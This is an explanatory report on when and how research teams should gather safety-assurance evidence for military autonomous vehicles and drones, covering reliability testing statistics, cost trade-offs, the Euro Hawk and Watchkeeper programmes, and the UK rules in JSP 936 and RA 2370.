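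A good vehicle can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is a tenth of the limit, the team should expect 0.3 failures during the run, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Littlewood and Wright explain that buyers of safety-critical software commonly require developers to remove every known fault. A failure therefore ends the test, and the engineers fix the fault and start a new failure-free run on the repaired software. Their paper is about how long that new run should be.

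Showing by testing that the most demanding systems are reliable enough would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, one test system would run for more than a million years before failing once, and 10,000 systems running together would take 114 years to produce a failure.

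Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could shorten the wait with a reliability growth model, which predicts the next version's failure rate from the trend of past repairs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the required failure rate and calculated that finding the last necessary bug would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

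The camp vehicle does not need to be that reliable. Butler and Finelli call anything between one failure in a thousand hours and one in ten million "moderate" reliability. A determined team could demonstrate the lower end of that range with a few months of testing, but no research budget could cover the testing needed to demonstrate the upper end.

### Why prototype hours count for less

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that test conditions represent real use, that nobody changes the software during the run and that the team notices every failure. Research prototypes usually break all of these assumptions.

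The most obvious change is to the software. Suppose the team retrains the detector every fortnight and drives for six hours on each of the ten working days in between. Each version is then driven for 60 hours, enough to show a rate below about 0.05 an hour. Over a year, 26 versions accumulate 1,560 hours, which would support a limit about 25 times lower if the team could combine them. To combine them, the team must show that none of the 25 changes made the vehicle worse, which requires records of what changed and why.

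Conditions are harder to judge. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same statistical distribution as the test inputs, and that "similar" is not good enough. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The operating history omits that mode because the supplier did not think it relevant. A new user whose inputs match the old ones except for that combination will see the software fail repeatedly.

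They also describe a developer who told assessors that a program did not depend on GPS at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. A military vehicle will encounter jamming in service, but a team is unlikely to encounter it on a quiet range unless it arranges for it.

Failures are hard to detect in any trial with a safety observer. When the observer presses the cut-off, the vehicle stops, and nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. A team that logs these events as "observer intervened, no incident" leaves out possible failures it needed to count. If the team has kept the sensor data, an engineer can replay the event later and find out. Storing the data takes some disk space during the trial, but data that was not stored may be impossible to recover afterwards.

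The rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because sensors get dirty, brakes wear and the seasons change. Butler and Finelli observe that a changing rate makes the problem harder, because the team then has to estimate a curve instead of a single number.

### Getting by with fewer hours

Test hours are seldom the only evidence, and a team that already has good reason to trust the vehicle needs fewer of them. Adelard's *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes how to calculate the number using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a limited belief held before the test, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours", and the method then assumes the worst case consistent with that belief.

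Here is what that could mean for the camp vehicle, with invented figures. The team wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours. In the least favourable situation, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.0001 an hour and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.001. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the vehicle meets the target is

0.9e^(−0.0001t) / (0.9e^(−0.0001t) + 0.1e^(−0.001t))

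This reaches 95% after about 830 hours, compared with the 3,000 hours that the simple formula requires. If the assessor starts only 50% sure, it takes about 3,270 hours, so the prior belief saves nothing. The saving depends on strong evidence from design and development. Test reports, design reviews and a traceable history of the training data could justify being 90% sure, but an assessor should not be that confident just because the engineers seem capable. A laboratory that discarded those records would have to run the other 2,170 hours.

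A project can also claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an airliner type may make a hundred million flights or more in its lifetime, although its makers might complete only about a thousand test flights before certification. Those flights are too few to support a claim about the whole lifetime, but together with the assurance work they can help support one about the first six months with a few aircraft. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet.

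Suppose each camp vehicle drives 1,000 hours a year. Fifty of them would drive 750,000 hours in fifteen years, while two would drive 1,000 hours in the first six months. The Army could start with two. This works only if somebody can detect failures in service and withdraw the vehicles quickly. Even then, a failure that kills someone in the first month is just as serious, however modest the safety claim was.

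### The choice as a calculation

A laboratory with ten projects does not know which of them will reach service. Suppose, using invented figures to show how the choice works, that one will. Full assurance of a project costs 1 unit if the team does it during research, when the engineers are still there and the design is easy to change, but 6 units if another team has to do it after the research has ended. Cheap records, at 0.05 units a project, would reduce that later cost to 2 units.

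| Policy | Spent on all ten projects early | Spent on the survivor late | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assure every project fully during research | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Do nothing early and assure the survivor | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Keep records on all ten, then finish the survivor | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

Waiting costs less than full early assurance here because the laboratory pays for the late work once instead of ten times, even though that work costs six times as much. Keeping records costs less than either. This result holds despite fairly large errors in the figures. With the other numbers unchanged, records could cost up to 0.4 units a project before the total exceeded that of waiting without them. They could also be much less useful than assumed and still be worth keeping, as long as they cut the late cost from 6 units to below 5.5.

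Whether assurance is worth its cost during research depends mostly on the project's chance of reaching service. If that chance is p, full early assurance costs 1, waiting has an expected cost of 6p, and keeping records has an expected cost of 0.05 + 2p. Keeping records is cheapest when p is between about 1% and 48%. Below that range, waiting is cheapest because records cost more than they save, and above it, full early assurance is cheapest.

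A project can move along that range. The driverless vehicle might start with a 10% chance. If the Army then names a unit that wants it, puts money in next year's budget and asks for fifty vehicles, the chance may rise to 60%. On these figures, the team should then move to full assurance, even if the technology is no more mature than it was a month earlier.

The calculation assumes that early work stays useful. If the design changes next month, a complete safety argument for it is partly wasted, so early assurance is less worthwhile than the table shows. Trial records lose less of their value because the facts about the trial do not change. They may become irrelevant to the new design, but the team can work out which ones still apply.

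It also leaves out the harm a vehicle could do. The laboratory cannot trade the safety of next month's trial against the odds of a later sale. The people on the range face the same danger whether the project has a 1% or a 90% chance of reaching service, so the team pays for the boundary, the observer and the cut-off in every case. The 0.05 units are the cost of records kept in addition to those precautions.

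The calculation also leaves out delay. If late assurance takes two years, soldiers spend those years carrying the stores themselves, or drivers keep making trips that the vehicle could have made. The figure of 6 units assumes that late assurance is possible. Sometimes it is not, because the evidence no longer exists, the supplier will not release it, or the only remedy is to change a design that the factory has already built. Suppose development costs 20 units and waiting adds a 10% risk that the surviving project can never be approved. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.2 units per project, which raises the cost of waiting from 0.6 to 0.8 units.

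### Euro Hawk

Germany came close to that last outcome with a large drone. Its armed forces were retiring the aircraft they used to collect radio and radar signals, and planned to put a German sensor package, ISIS, into an existing American high-altitude drone, the Global Hawk. In January 2007 the government signed a contract with a company that EADS and Northrop Grumman had set up for the purpose. AIN's *Germany Cancels Further Euro Hawk Procurement* (2013) valued it at $559 million. The defence ministry acquired one demonstrator and planned to buy four production aircraft.

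In May 2013 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, stopped the Euro Hawk project. Keul, Brugger and colleagues (2014), Green members of the German parliament, attributed the decision to problems with approval for civil airspace and unforeseeable cost risks in a set of parliamentary questions, *Konsequenzen aus dem Rüstungsprojekt „Euro Hawk“*. By then Germany had spent up to €668 million. The Greens were in opposition and wanted to embarrass the government, but they drew on a report by the federal auditors and on briefings to parliament's defence committee. According to their summary, the people responsible had long known about the problems and kept investing for years.

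An auditor, Angelika Bauch, told the parliamentary inquiry that "project controls did not work", according to Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures*. She thought the ministry should have reassessed the Euro Hawk programme in 2011, two years before the programme stopped.

One cause was that the US government had classified documents the German certification authorities needed, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr*, a later set of questions about a possible replacement. The Global Hawk was already flying, but Germany did not own the evidence about it. Without the documents, Germany would have had to produce much of the proof itself, years after the design was complete. Northrop Grumman promised to hand over the documents for the replacement, a naval version of the same aircraft.

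At little cost, the ministry could have asked its certification authority before signing which documents it would need, and then made their delivery a condition of the contract. Keul and colleagues asked whether future contracts would oblige suppliers to produce the certification documents and pay for any extra tests. Similarly, a research team buying a ready-made chassis or a trained model has much more leverage to get test records and details of the training data before it chooses a supplier than afterwards.

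The €668 million overstates the loss from neglected assurance, because it also paid for the sensors, and the ministry maintained that the money spent on ISIS would benefit a successor. A single failure also cannot show how often late certification goes wrong, but this case shows that starting late can lead to the loss of the whole system and a delay in replacing it. Germany retired the last of the old aircraft in 2010, and by August 2014 it had neither a replacement nor a decision on which aircraft would carry the sensors.

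### Watchkeeper

Britain's Watchkeeper surveillance drone received its approval years late. The Ministry of Defence ordered 54 of the drones for the Army from Thales in 2005 and expected to have them in service in 2010. The Army received clearance for routine flying in 2014, and the programme did not reach full operating capability until 2018. The programme cost more than £1 billion, and in November 2024 the defence secretary announced that the Army would retire the aircraft.

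Certification accounted for a good part of the delay. The Military Aviation Authority did not exist when the Ministry ordered the aircraft, which then had to satisfy the new regulator under rules introduced mid-programme, after the Nimrod Review. This complicates the argument for early assurance, because a team that had finished a safety case in 2008 would probably have had to rebuild much of it. Basic evidence, such as test results tied to a known software version, is more likely to remain usable after the rules change than a finished safety argument.

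Neither aircraft was autonomous in the Ministry of Defence's sense, because people on the ground decided where it went and automated functions flew it there. The two programmes are therefore of little help in working out how to assure a machine that picks its own route, or a detector trained on images. They are more relevant to problems common to all complex systems, such as evidence held by a supplier, a regulator who gets involved late, and managers who keep spending because they have already spent so much. Access to civil airspace was also central to Euro Hawk but is irrelevant to a vehicle that stays inside a camp.

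Machine learning probably makes a late start on assurance worse. An engineer can measure a wing's strength years after it was built, but if a laboratory has deleted the images it used to train a detector, nobody can establish later whether they included a soldier lying in the grass. The new team can still test the detector or train another one.

### Does early assurance slow discovery?

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. One official said that people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and value it less than running towards delivery. Others may regard it as a box-ticking exercise, or assume that anything the Ministry of Defence buys has already been assured.

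The complaint has some merit, because researchers learn by changing things and a full safety argument adds work to every change. If the driverless vehicle's team retrains its detector every fortnight and needs three days each time to update the argument, it loses almost a third of its working time. It may also start to avoid changes that are awkward to document, including the ones it would have learned most from. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three American workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) accept that too strong a requirement backed by government enforcement may stifle innovation.

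But the same report also argues the opposite, and more forcefully. Topcu and colleagues say that a lack of assurance lengthens development, raises costs and increases patching after delivery, and can leave a technology unavailable when people most need it. They conclude that no good can come from autonomy without proper assurance. They were summarising expert discussions and did not compare projects that started assurance early with projects that started it late.

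British regulators took a similar view at a workshop in Manchester on 2 September 2024. Six bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Civil Aviation Authority, met to discuss robots that inspect railways, nuclear sites, piers and fires. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants thought an early safety case enabled the design work and was a vital part of the evidence. They were also willing to design robots for assurance from the start.

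Regulators are likely to want evidence early, and the research centre that held the workshop exists partly to promote that idea. None of the six bodies regulates military equipment, and the workshop produced no figures for the cost of early or late assurance. But the early evidence the regulators wanted was fairly modest. Abeywickrama and colleagues list a systematic analysis of hazards and security, and a record showing that the engineers considered several designs before choosing one. The evidence should also be proportionate to the complexity of what the robot does.

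That is much closer to the 0.05 units in the calculation than to the full 1. Engineers who complain about assurance usually mean the finished safety case, while a regulator who asks for an early one may mean a hazard list and a page on why the team rejected the other designs. UK policy, which applies to AI research at every level of maturity, also calls for proportionate effort. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that some organisations have not worked out how much risk each system carries, so nobody there can say what effort would be proportionate. Managers may then demand full assurance out of caution, or none because they are in a hurry.

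Design can reduce the conflict further. The group that discussed the nuclear robot recommended limiting safety claims to the autonomous parts and relying on proven technology elsewhere. Workshop participants also wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety systems are independent. For the driverless vehicle, this is a reason to build the lidar monitor early. The researchers can then retrain the detector as often as they like without changing the monitor or most of the evidence about it. They still have to check that changes to the detector do not affect the monitor through a shared computer or power supply.

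### Can a project buy assurance later?

Waiting also assumes that somebody will be available to do the work. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that defence's AI assurance capabilities were "nascent" and "not mature", with pockets of excellence in more traditional kinds of testing. The Ministry lacks technical staff, secure computing and places to test in realistic conditions, so several interviewees called outside suppliers critical.

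Assurance suppliers often cannot see the training data or learn how the forces will use a system, because the information is secret. Britain has no established certification for assurance companies, so buyers struggle to judge their quality. Companies also hesitate to invest in assurance services for a project that may not survive its pilot stage. The laboratory faces the same uncertainty, and a one-in-ten chance that a system will enter service gives suppliers little reason to hire specialists.

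The market for AI assurance is growing, at least across the whole economy. Karner and colleagues cite an estimate that it contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024, and a projection of £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption fall. Because the projection covers every industry, it is little help in judging whether a defence project could soon find security-cleared engineers. Much of the money for autonomy in British defence will not arrive until 2027, and interviewees expected procurement to stay slower than the development of AI.

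Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and some interviewees sell assurance. Even so, officials and suppliers described many of the same obstacles. A laboratory that plans to buy all its assurance after a successful trial should allow for waiting time as well as cost.

### Cheaper evidence

The timing would matter less if evidence became cheap enough, and some of the savings may come from using evidence better. Michael Standish studied software for British defence in a doctorate sponsored by Dstl. In *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, he looked for an alternative to the traditional approach, in which developers follow a prescribed process throughout the software's life and assessors check that they met each objective. He built a tool that compares combinations of independent evidence, including their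 cost and the time they take, and tried it on several defence case studies. He concluded that diverse evidence can reach a level of compliance equivalent to that of the full process.

This is useful for a laboratory because prototypes rarely follow a prescribed process. A team might make up for missing development records with extra testing, code analysis and experience in use. It would still need the records that make the test results meaningful.

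Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend reference assurance cases, similar to York's and Adelard's templates, and expect them to reduce the time needed to write a new case. This seems likely, since the argument about staying inside a boundary is much the same for many ground vehicles. But a template supplies claims and no evidence. There is also the danger, seen with Nimrod, that a team will fill in the boxes without thinking about its own machine.

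Other researchers have tried to automate the argument. DARPA, the US defence research agency, set up the Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS) programme to help evaluators judge software evidence more quickly. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that starts from a safety goal and breaks it into smaller ones, searching a store of evidence at each step. If the tool finds enough support for a goal, it stops dividing that goal, and if it has already proved the same point elsewhere in the argument, it links to that proof. Otherwise, it uses diagrams of the system's design to divide the goal again.

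Ramakrishna and colleagues demonstrated their method on an emergency braking system for a remote-control car that follows another around an indoor track. They offered lower cost as a hypothesis. People still had to run the tests, decide whether the evidence was good enough, connect it to the right parts of the car and write the first claim. A model car on an indoor track is also very different from a vehicle operating among soldiers.

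Testing software can also become more efficient. Random tests are slow to find rare failures. If one input in 10,000 causes a failure, a team may run many thousands of tests before seeing one. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines random sampling with symbolic analysis, which reasons about whole groups of inputs at once, to put a reliable limit on how often a program fails. This method suits a planner or a braking rule whose code an analyst can follow. It does less to reduce the hours of physical testing, because analysing the code can't show that the brakes fade on a wet slope.

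Formal proof began to take much less work during 2026, as AI models became able to write computer-checkable proofs about ordinary software. The monitor on the camp vehicle suits formal proof because its stopping rule is short and exact. A proof could cover every combination of speed and distance, which no number of test runs can do, though it would still depend on the assumed braking rate for wet ground. The detector is a poor candidate, because nobody can write an exact definition of what a soldier under a camouflage net looks like to a camera.

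Cheaper methods do not necessarily favour waiting. If automation halved every figure in the calculation, the three policies would keep the same order. Waiting would match record-keeping only if automation cut the cost of late assurance without records from 6 units to about 2.5, while the cost with records stayed at 2. Automation may well do that for arguments, proofs and analyses of stored code, but it cannot reconstruct unrecorded facts such as which version was running on a given day or why the observer pressed the cut-off.

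## What rules govern an experiment that has no full safety case?

A team without a safety case still needs permission to run its experiment, and somebody has to accept the risk to life. In British defence, two sets of rules cover this situation directly. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, applies to AI on land, at sea, in the air and in offices. Regulatory Article 2370 (RA 2370) applies to trials in military aviation and has had separate rules for experiments since 2026. The driverless vehicle's team must follow JSP 936, along with the general duty to keep risks tolerable and ALARP. A team that flies a swarm of drones must follow RA 2370 as well.

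### What JSP 936 requires of researchers

The Ministry of Defence expects its staff to apply JSP 936 from the moment someone sees a possible use for AI. The policy binds trials units as well as researchers at every TRL. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff apply as far as they can. Under these definitions, staff must apply the Ministry's five ethical principles whatever the TRL, and should keep the effort proportionate. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

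Before the driverless vehicle's first trial, its team must therefore assess the ethical and safety risks early in the project and record where the training data came from. It must repeat the ethical assessment if the project changes materially, for example if the Army asks for a vehicle that follows people. If the researchers collect images by asking soldiers to walk in front of the vehicle, the Ministry's rules on research with human participants also apply. This work is not a safety case, though much of it would later help to support one.

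A research team often cannot meet every requirement. JSP 936 calls for separate sets of training, test and verification data, and a team with only a few hundred usable images may have too few to divide. The policy then allows tailoring, in which the team leaves the requirement out but must assess and manage the extra risk, perhaps by keeping the observer and the cut-off switch in place for longer. Tailoring is meant for requirements that a team can't meet, and the policy does not list cost or inconvenience as grounds for it.

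The cover note is less strict, describing JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that fall short should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The note also warns against inadvertently handicapping essential research and development. The Ministry still rules out using AI for some applications because they are so hard to assure, and a team must halt development safely if severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent.

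Research teams must also hand over a record of the assumptions, known errors and weaknesses of any model they build for real use, and the next user must understand the risk before reusing the model. Each large defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how it develops and uses AI. When AI moves from a laboratory to an operational command, the laboratory's officer must check that the command has proper lines of accountability, and the command's officer must accept the risk.

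### Who approves the ethical risk?

Every use of AI within the policy's scope needs an ethical risk rating, which combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior officials, or ministers in exceptional cases |
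| Major | A department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The rating depends on the risk that remains when the safeguards work as intended. This helps researchers, because an immature vehicle on an empty range, with an observer and a cut-off, could reasonably rate as minor. But if the safeguards are flawed, for example because the cut-off shares a hidden fault with the geofence, the rating will be too low, and the people who should have examined the project may never hear of it.

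AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention, as do novel and contentious applications. If the driverless vehicle's team lent its navigation software to an armed vehicle, the armed vehicle project would need its own assessment and would go to the Ministry's central AI policy unit if rated high. Even after ethical approval, the duty holder must still decide that the risk to life is tolerable and ALARP before a trial can run.

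Outsiders can't easily predict a rating because the Ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page produced with Dstl for AI research teams. The page advises teams to ask their contact at the Ministry or Dstl. Suppliers do have the Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which the law firm Burges Salmon calls an important indication of how the Ministry expects them to design AI and produce evidence about it.

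### What happened in the first year

By October 2025, when the Ministry of Defence reviewed its own progress, 17 organisations, including Dstl and the three armed services, had each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer (*Laying the Groundwork*, 2025). The Ministry described the whole effort as at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the officers named a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people as the main problem. Turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses of AI was also unfinished.

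To keep development fast, organisations manage ethical risks at the lowest appropriate level. For most research projects, someone fairly close to the work probably gives the approval. That person knows the project well but may also want it to succeed. The officers expected more AI to pass from research teams to operational commands, and some organisations were setting up groups to coordinate the transfers.

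The review relies on what the organisations reported about themselves. It does not include how many projects received each rating, or how many an approver changed or stopped. It is good evidence that the Ministry has appointed people and set up procedures, but weak evidence that those procedures catch dangerous experiments.

The policy, JSP 936, may soon change. It dates from November 2024, and the Ministry promised to review it at least every two years. In December 2025, officials told outside advisers that they thought the department's approach to AI needed refreshing, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The advisers asked for a clear explanation of "AI assurance" and more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI. In its June 2026 letter, the Ministry promised a new strategic approach and more work on the legal and ethical framework. CSIS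 was still treating JSP 936 as the Ministry's AI directive in 2026.

### When does a flight count as an experiment?

Military aviation has more specific rules. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 2370*, which reached its sixth issue in 2026, a flight trial can endanger people in two ways. The flying may be riskier than routine operations, and flawed results may undermine a later safety case. The Authority tells duty holders that the later use of the results may be the greater danger. For example, a false conclusion that a swarm avoids collisions could endanger people for years wherever the fleet flies, not just those near the range during the trial. The rules for experiments therefore reduce the paperwork for the flight and restrict what anyone may do with the results.

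An organisation may class a flight as experimentation if its purpose is to explore a concept quickly, assess feasibility or reduce risk early in procurement. Nobody may require a formal package of evidence from it. The results must also be neither intended nor reasonably likely to support an argument that a risk is ALARP, or that the system is fit for purpose, complies with its requirements or should be cleared for use. If the results may reasonably be expected to support a safety case, the flight is test and evaluation, a planned trial that produces evidence.

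"Reasonable likelihood" is the hardest part to apply because the Authority sets no numerical threshold for it. A laboratory that has no customer and wants to know whether a drone can follow a river by camera is clearly experimenting. The work is clearly not an experiment if next year's clearance plan already lists the river flights as evidence. Sensible people could disagree about how to classify a project with a one-in-five chance of reaching service.

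Any new or novel flying with a raised risk to life should follow the rules for experiments unless it is formal test and evaluation, even if it is called a demonstration or a prototype. RA 2370 does not cover purely engineering-led ground tests that do not operate the aircraft as intended, so a team can run swarm software on laboratory computers without following these rules.

### The X suffix and the approval board

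The Authority divides test and evaluation into five categories.

| Category | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developmental | Fly at or beyond existing limits, or test a novel design or technique | The first flight of a new aircraft |
| 2. Flight safety-critical | Gather evidence for clearing a safety-critical system on a production-standard aircraft | Collision avoidance |
| 3. Production | Check a newly built aircraft, or newly installed equipment | A flight after leaving the factory |
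| 4. Non-flight-safety-critical | Assess new equipment or software that does not affect flight safety | Mission software |
| 5. Operational | Find out how well the aircraft does its job, and develop tactics | Weapon effectiveness |

An experiment takes the number of the category it most resembles, followed by an X. A novel swarm technique on prototype aircraft would usually be 1X, while an experiment with tactics for an established drone might be 5X. An organisation may run experiments only in categories for which it has approval, so a unit approved only for category 5 cannot fly a 1X experiment, even if nobody plans to use the results.

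An approval board considers each trial before detailed planning starts and can reject it. The board acts for the duty holder or, at a contractor, for the accountable manager. It examines the hazards, agrees the level of risk and who owns it, confirms the category, and checks that the people involved are competent.

For an X trial, the board may relax the qualifications required of the crew and the trial supervisor, but not the minimum for its own members. A formal category 1 trial of a crewed aircraft needs a top-grade test pilot aboard. In the 1X version, the board decides what qualifications the crew needs, but at least one board member must still be a top-grade test pilot or flight test engineer, so an expert still examines the plan.

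The board may also accept fewer documents, typically a short statement of objectives and hypotheses with a risk assessment. The experimenters are exempt from the usual requirements for formal data generation and analysis after each flight, but they should mark everything they write about the results as exploratory and non-evidential. The activity should move up to the full category, with fully qualified people, if someone later intends to use the results as evidence, if such use becomes likely, or if the risk changes materially.

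These conditions have less legal force than they might seem to, because the Authority sets out its rules at different levels. The regulation, worded with "shall", requires competent people to govern experiments and duty holders to issue orders about them. The marking and the move to a full category are "acceptable means of compliance", worded with "should", so an organisation that omitted them would have to satisfy the Authority that it was meeting the regulation in some other way. The shorter paperwork is only guidance, so a board can ask for more.

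The aircraft itself may need a permit to fly, in addition to the board's approval of the trial. Such a permit generally allows an aircraft to fly under stated conditions before its makers have shown that it meets the full airworthiness rules. The Authority covers military development aircraft in another article, RA 5880, which RA 2370 cites when it lists the airworthiness specialists who may sit on an approval board. RA 2370 does not exempt experimental trials from needing a permit.

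### Small drones and hired aircraft

The X category does not exist for small drones. An organisation that regularly tests them should hold a Pre-Approved Test Clearance, which sets out what it may do without asking the Military Aviation Authority each time. The organisation applies by describing its people, orders, risk management and the freedoms it wants, such as flying heavier drones than usual or flying beyond the pilot's sight. The clearance can also cover complex swarming and autonomous operation, but these need a stronger justification, close contact with the Authority and, typically, people with the qualifications expected for larger drones. If small drones interact with crewed aircraft during a trial, the qualification rules for crewed aircraft take precedence.

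As a result, RA 2370 does not require the results of small-drone trials to be labelled non-evidential. A laboratory could test its swarm algorithm on small drones first and later use the results in an argument about those drones. The results would be weaker evidence about larger aircraft, which turn more slowly and need more room. Under JSP 936, a team that demonstrates AI in one environment and fields it in another must analyse and mitigate the differences.

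Another article, RA 1167, covers civil-registered aircraft that the Ministry hires for military work. The Authority suggests using the experimentation category on such aircraft for rapid rounds of development, limited demonstrations, and choosing which product to assess further. For example, a laboratory might hire a company's aircraft to compare three cameras over two weeks. The company may have no experience of military trials, so an organisation endorsed by the Authority can supply the approval board and decide what expertise the trial needs.

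### What changed during consultation

The Military Aviation Authority's first draft of *RA2370 Issue 6*, on which comments closed on 3 February 2026, lacked the strictest conditions on experiments. It already had the X suffix and the relaxed qualifications, but it defined an experiment loosely, as flying that aims at insight "rather than solely generating and then analysing data". It had no test of how people would use the results, no label and no instruction to move up a category. Its experimentation rules would not have stopped a team from flying a 1X trial with a less qualified crew and later putting the results into a safety case.

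The Military Aviation Authority's second draft of *RA2370 Issue 6*, open for comment until 24 April, closed that gap. It gave experimentation its own regulation and introduced the test of likely use, the label and the escalation rule. The Authority said it had responded to feedback by extensively rewriting the section to clarify its purpose, scope and safeguards.

The final version added the rule that limits an organisation to its approved categories. It also lowered some of the qualifications required for formal trials of larger drones. In category 1, the second draft required the trial supervisor and one crew member to be graduates of a specialist drone-testing course. The final version accepts less specialised training for both.

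The second draft included a useful sentence, since removed, that told duty holders to choose a category on the basis of credible risk and not "convenience, resource availability, or programme pressure". The Authority's published summaries do not explain the removal, and the Authority may have thought the point obvious. But programme pressure is the most likely reason for a team to call a trial an experiment when it already hopes to use the results. That pressure may well grow, since the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced that the leaders of the taskforce, whose aims include swarms, have the authority to move quickly.

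### A swarm experiment and its logs

Suppose a laboratory has written an algorithm that keeps eight drones at least 30 metres apart when radio links between them fail. The drones are too large to be classed as small. Nobody has asked for the system, so the approval board agrees to a 1X experiment. Each drone has a remote pilot who can take control.

The team flies 40 times and deliberately cuts a link 300 times. The drones never come closer than 30 metres to each other. Halfway through, the researchers rewrite the algorithm, so only 150 of the link losses test the final version. During those 150, remote pilots take control twice because two drones seem to be converging. Six months later, a project team that wants to buy a swarm asks for the logs, hoping to write "300 link losses without a breach" in its Air System Safety Case, the safety case for a military aircraft and the way people operate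 and support it.

| What the project team wants to do | May it? |
|---|---|
| Use the logs to plan the next experimental flight | Yes. The Authority allows analysis that helps an experiment progress safely in steps |
| Pick this algorithm over a rival for further assessment | Yes, as long as it does not present the choice as proof of fitness for purpose |
| Design a formal trial around the two moments when pilots took over | Yes |
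| Cite the 300 link losses in the safety case | No |
| Copy the result into a new report without the label | No. The flights are still experimental |
| List "drones converge after a link loss" as a hazard | Yes, on a sensible reading of the rule |
| Train the next version of the algorithm on the logs | RA 2370 does not address this |

The hazard entry is allowed because the restriction covers only results that *support* an argument for safety or clearance, and two drones converging is a reason to doubt the safety claim. A known danger should not be left out of a safety case merely because it was found on an informal flight, and the Ministry's standard requires contractors to look for evidence against their own claims. Evidence of a hazard also needs less careful collection than evidence of safety, because one real near miss proves that near misses can happen, whereas 300 clean results are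 convincing only if the conditions, the software version and the measurements were right.

Training a model on the experimental logs is more awkward. It involves no safety claim yet, but a safety case for a machine-learned component normally includes an argument that the training data was suitable, and the laboratory has marked its description of that data as non-evidential. A prudent developer would train on the logs, document where they came from, and verify the new model only on data from formal trials. JSP 936 recommends collecting verification data separately where possible.

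Once the project team makes its request, someone intends to use the results as evidence, so further flights for that purpose should move from 1X to category 1. RA 2370 has no procedure for upgrading the 40 flights already completed, so the project team should expect to repeat the relevant ones.

### Does the rule waste good evidence?

The logs are weaker evidence than they first appear. At 95% confidence, 300 link losses without a breach would put the failure rate below about 1%. Only 150 of them tested the final algorithm, which raises the limit to 2%. If both pilot takeovers prevented a breach, the final version failed twice in 150 link losses, and the limit is about 4%. A project team that quoted the 1% figure would be claiming about a quarter of the limit that the data can safely support. In a formal trial, the team could have avoided part of this problem by deciding in advance how to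 count a takeover.

Another danger is selecting results after the tests are done. Suppose the laboratory tested five algorithms, each with a true failure rate of 2% per link loss. Any particular algorithm has a chance of 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, of getting through 150 link losses without a failure. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The project team would naturally ask for the logs of the algorithm that had no failures. Experiments are especially prone to this problem because their purpose is to try many ideas and keep the best.

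The rule is still cruder than it needs to be, because an automatic label gives good and bad experiments alike a weight of zero. On Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence, a carefully recorded experiment could score higher than a careless formal trial. If the pilots had never intervened and the records were excellent, the project team would still lose 150 sound results and have to repeat about 20 flights.

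Whether this matters depends on how much extra time a formal flight takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an experimental flight takes one day of the team's time and a formal one takes 1.75 days. Flying formally takes an extra 0.75 days now, but saves a 1.75-day formal flight later if somebody needs the evidence and the algorithm has not changed. It is worth doing when the chance of both is above 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

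Early in the project, there may be a 10% chance that anyone will field the swarm and a 25% chance that this version survives. The chance of both is 2.5%, so the X category saves a lot of effort and wastes almost nothing. Once the algorithm has settled and the Army has named a unit that wants the swarm, those chances might rise to 60% and 80%. The chance of both is then 48%, and formal flights are the better choice. The escalation rule would require them by then anyway, because evidential use has become likely.

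The rule fits these figures less well in the middle of the probability range. At a combined chance of 25%, a board could well count that as a reasonable likelihood of evidential use and insist on formal flights, although experiments would still be cheaper on these figures. Because the rule gives no number, different boards will probably set different thresholds.

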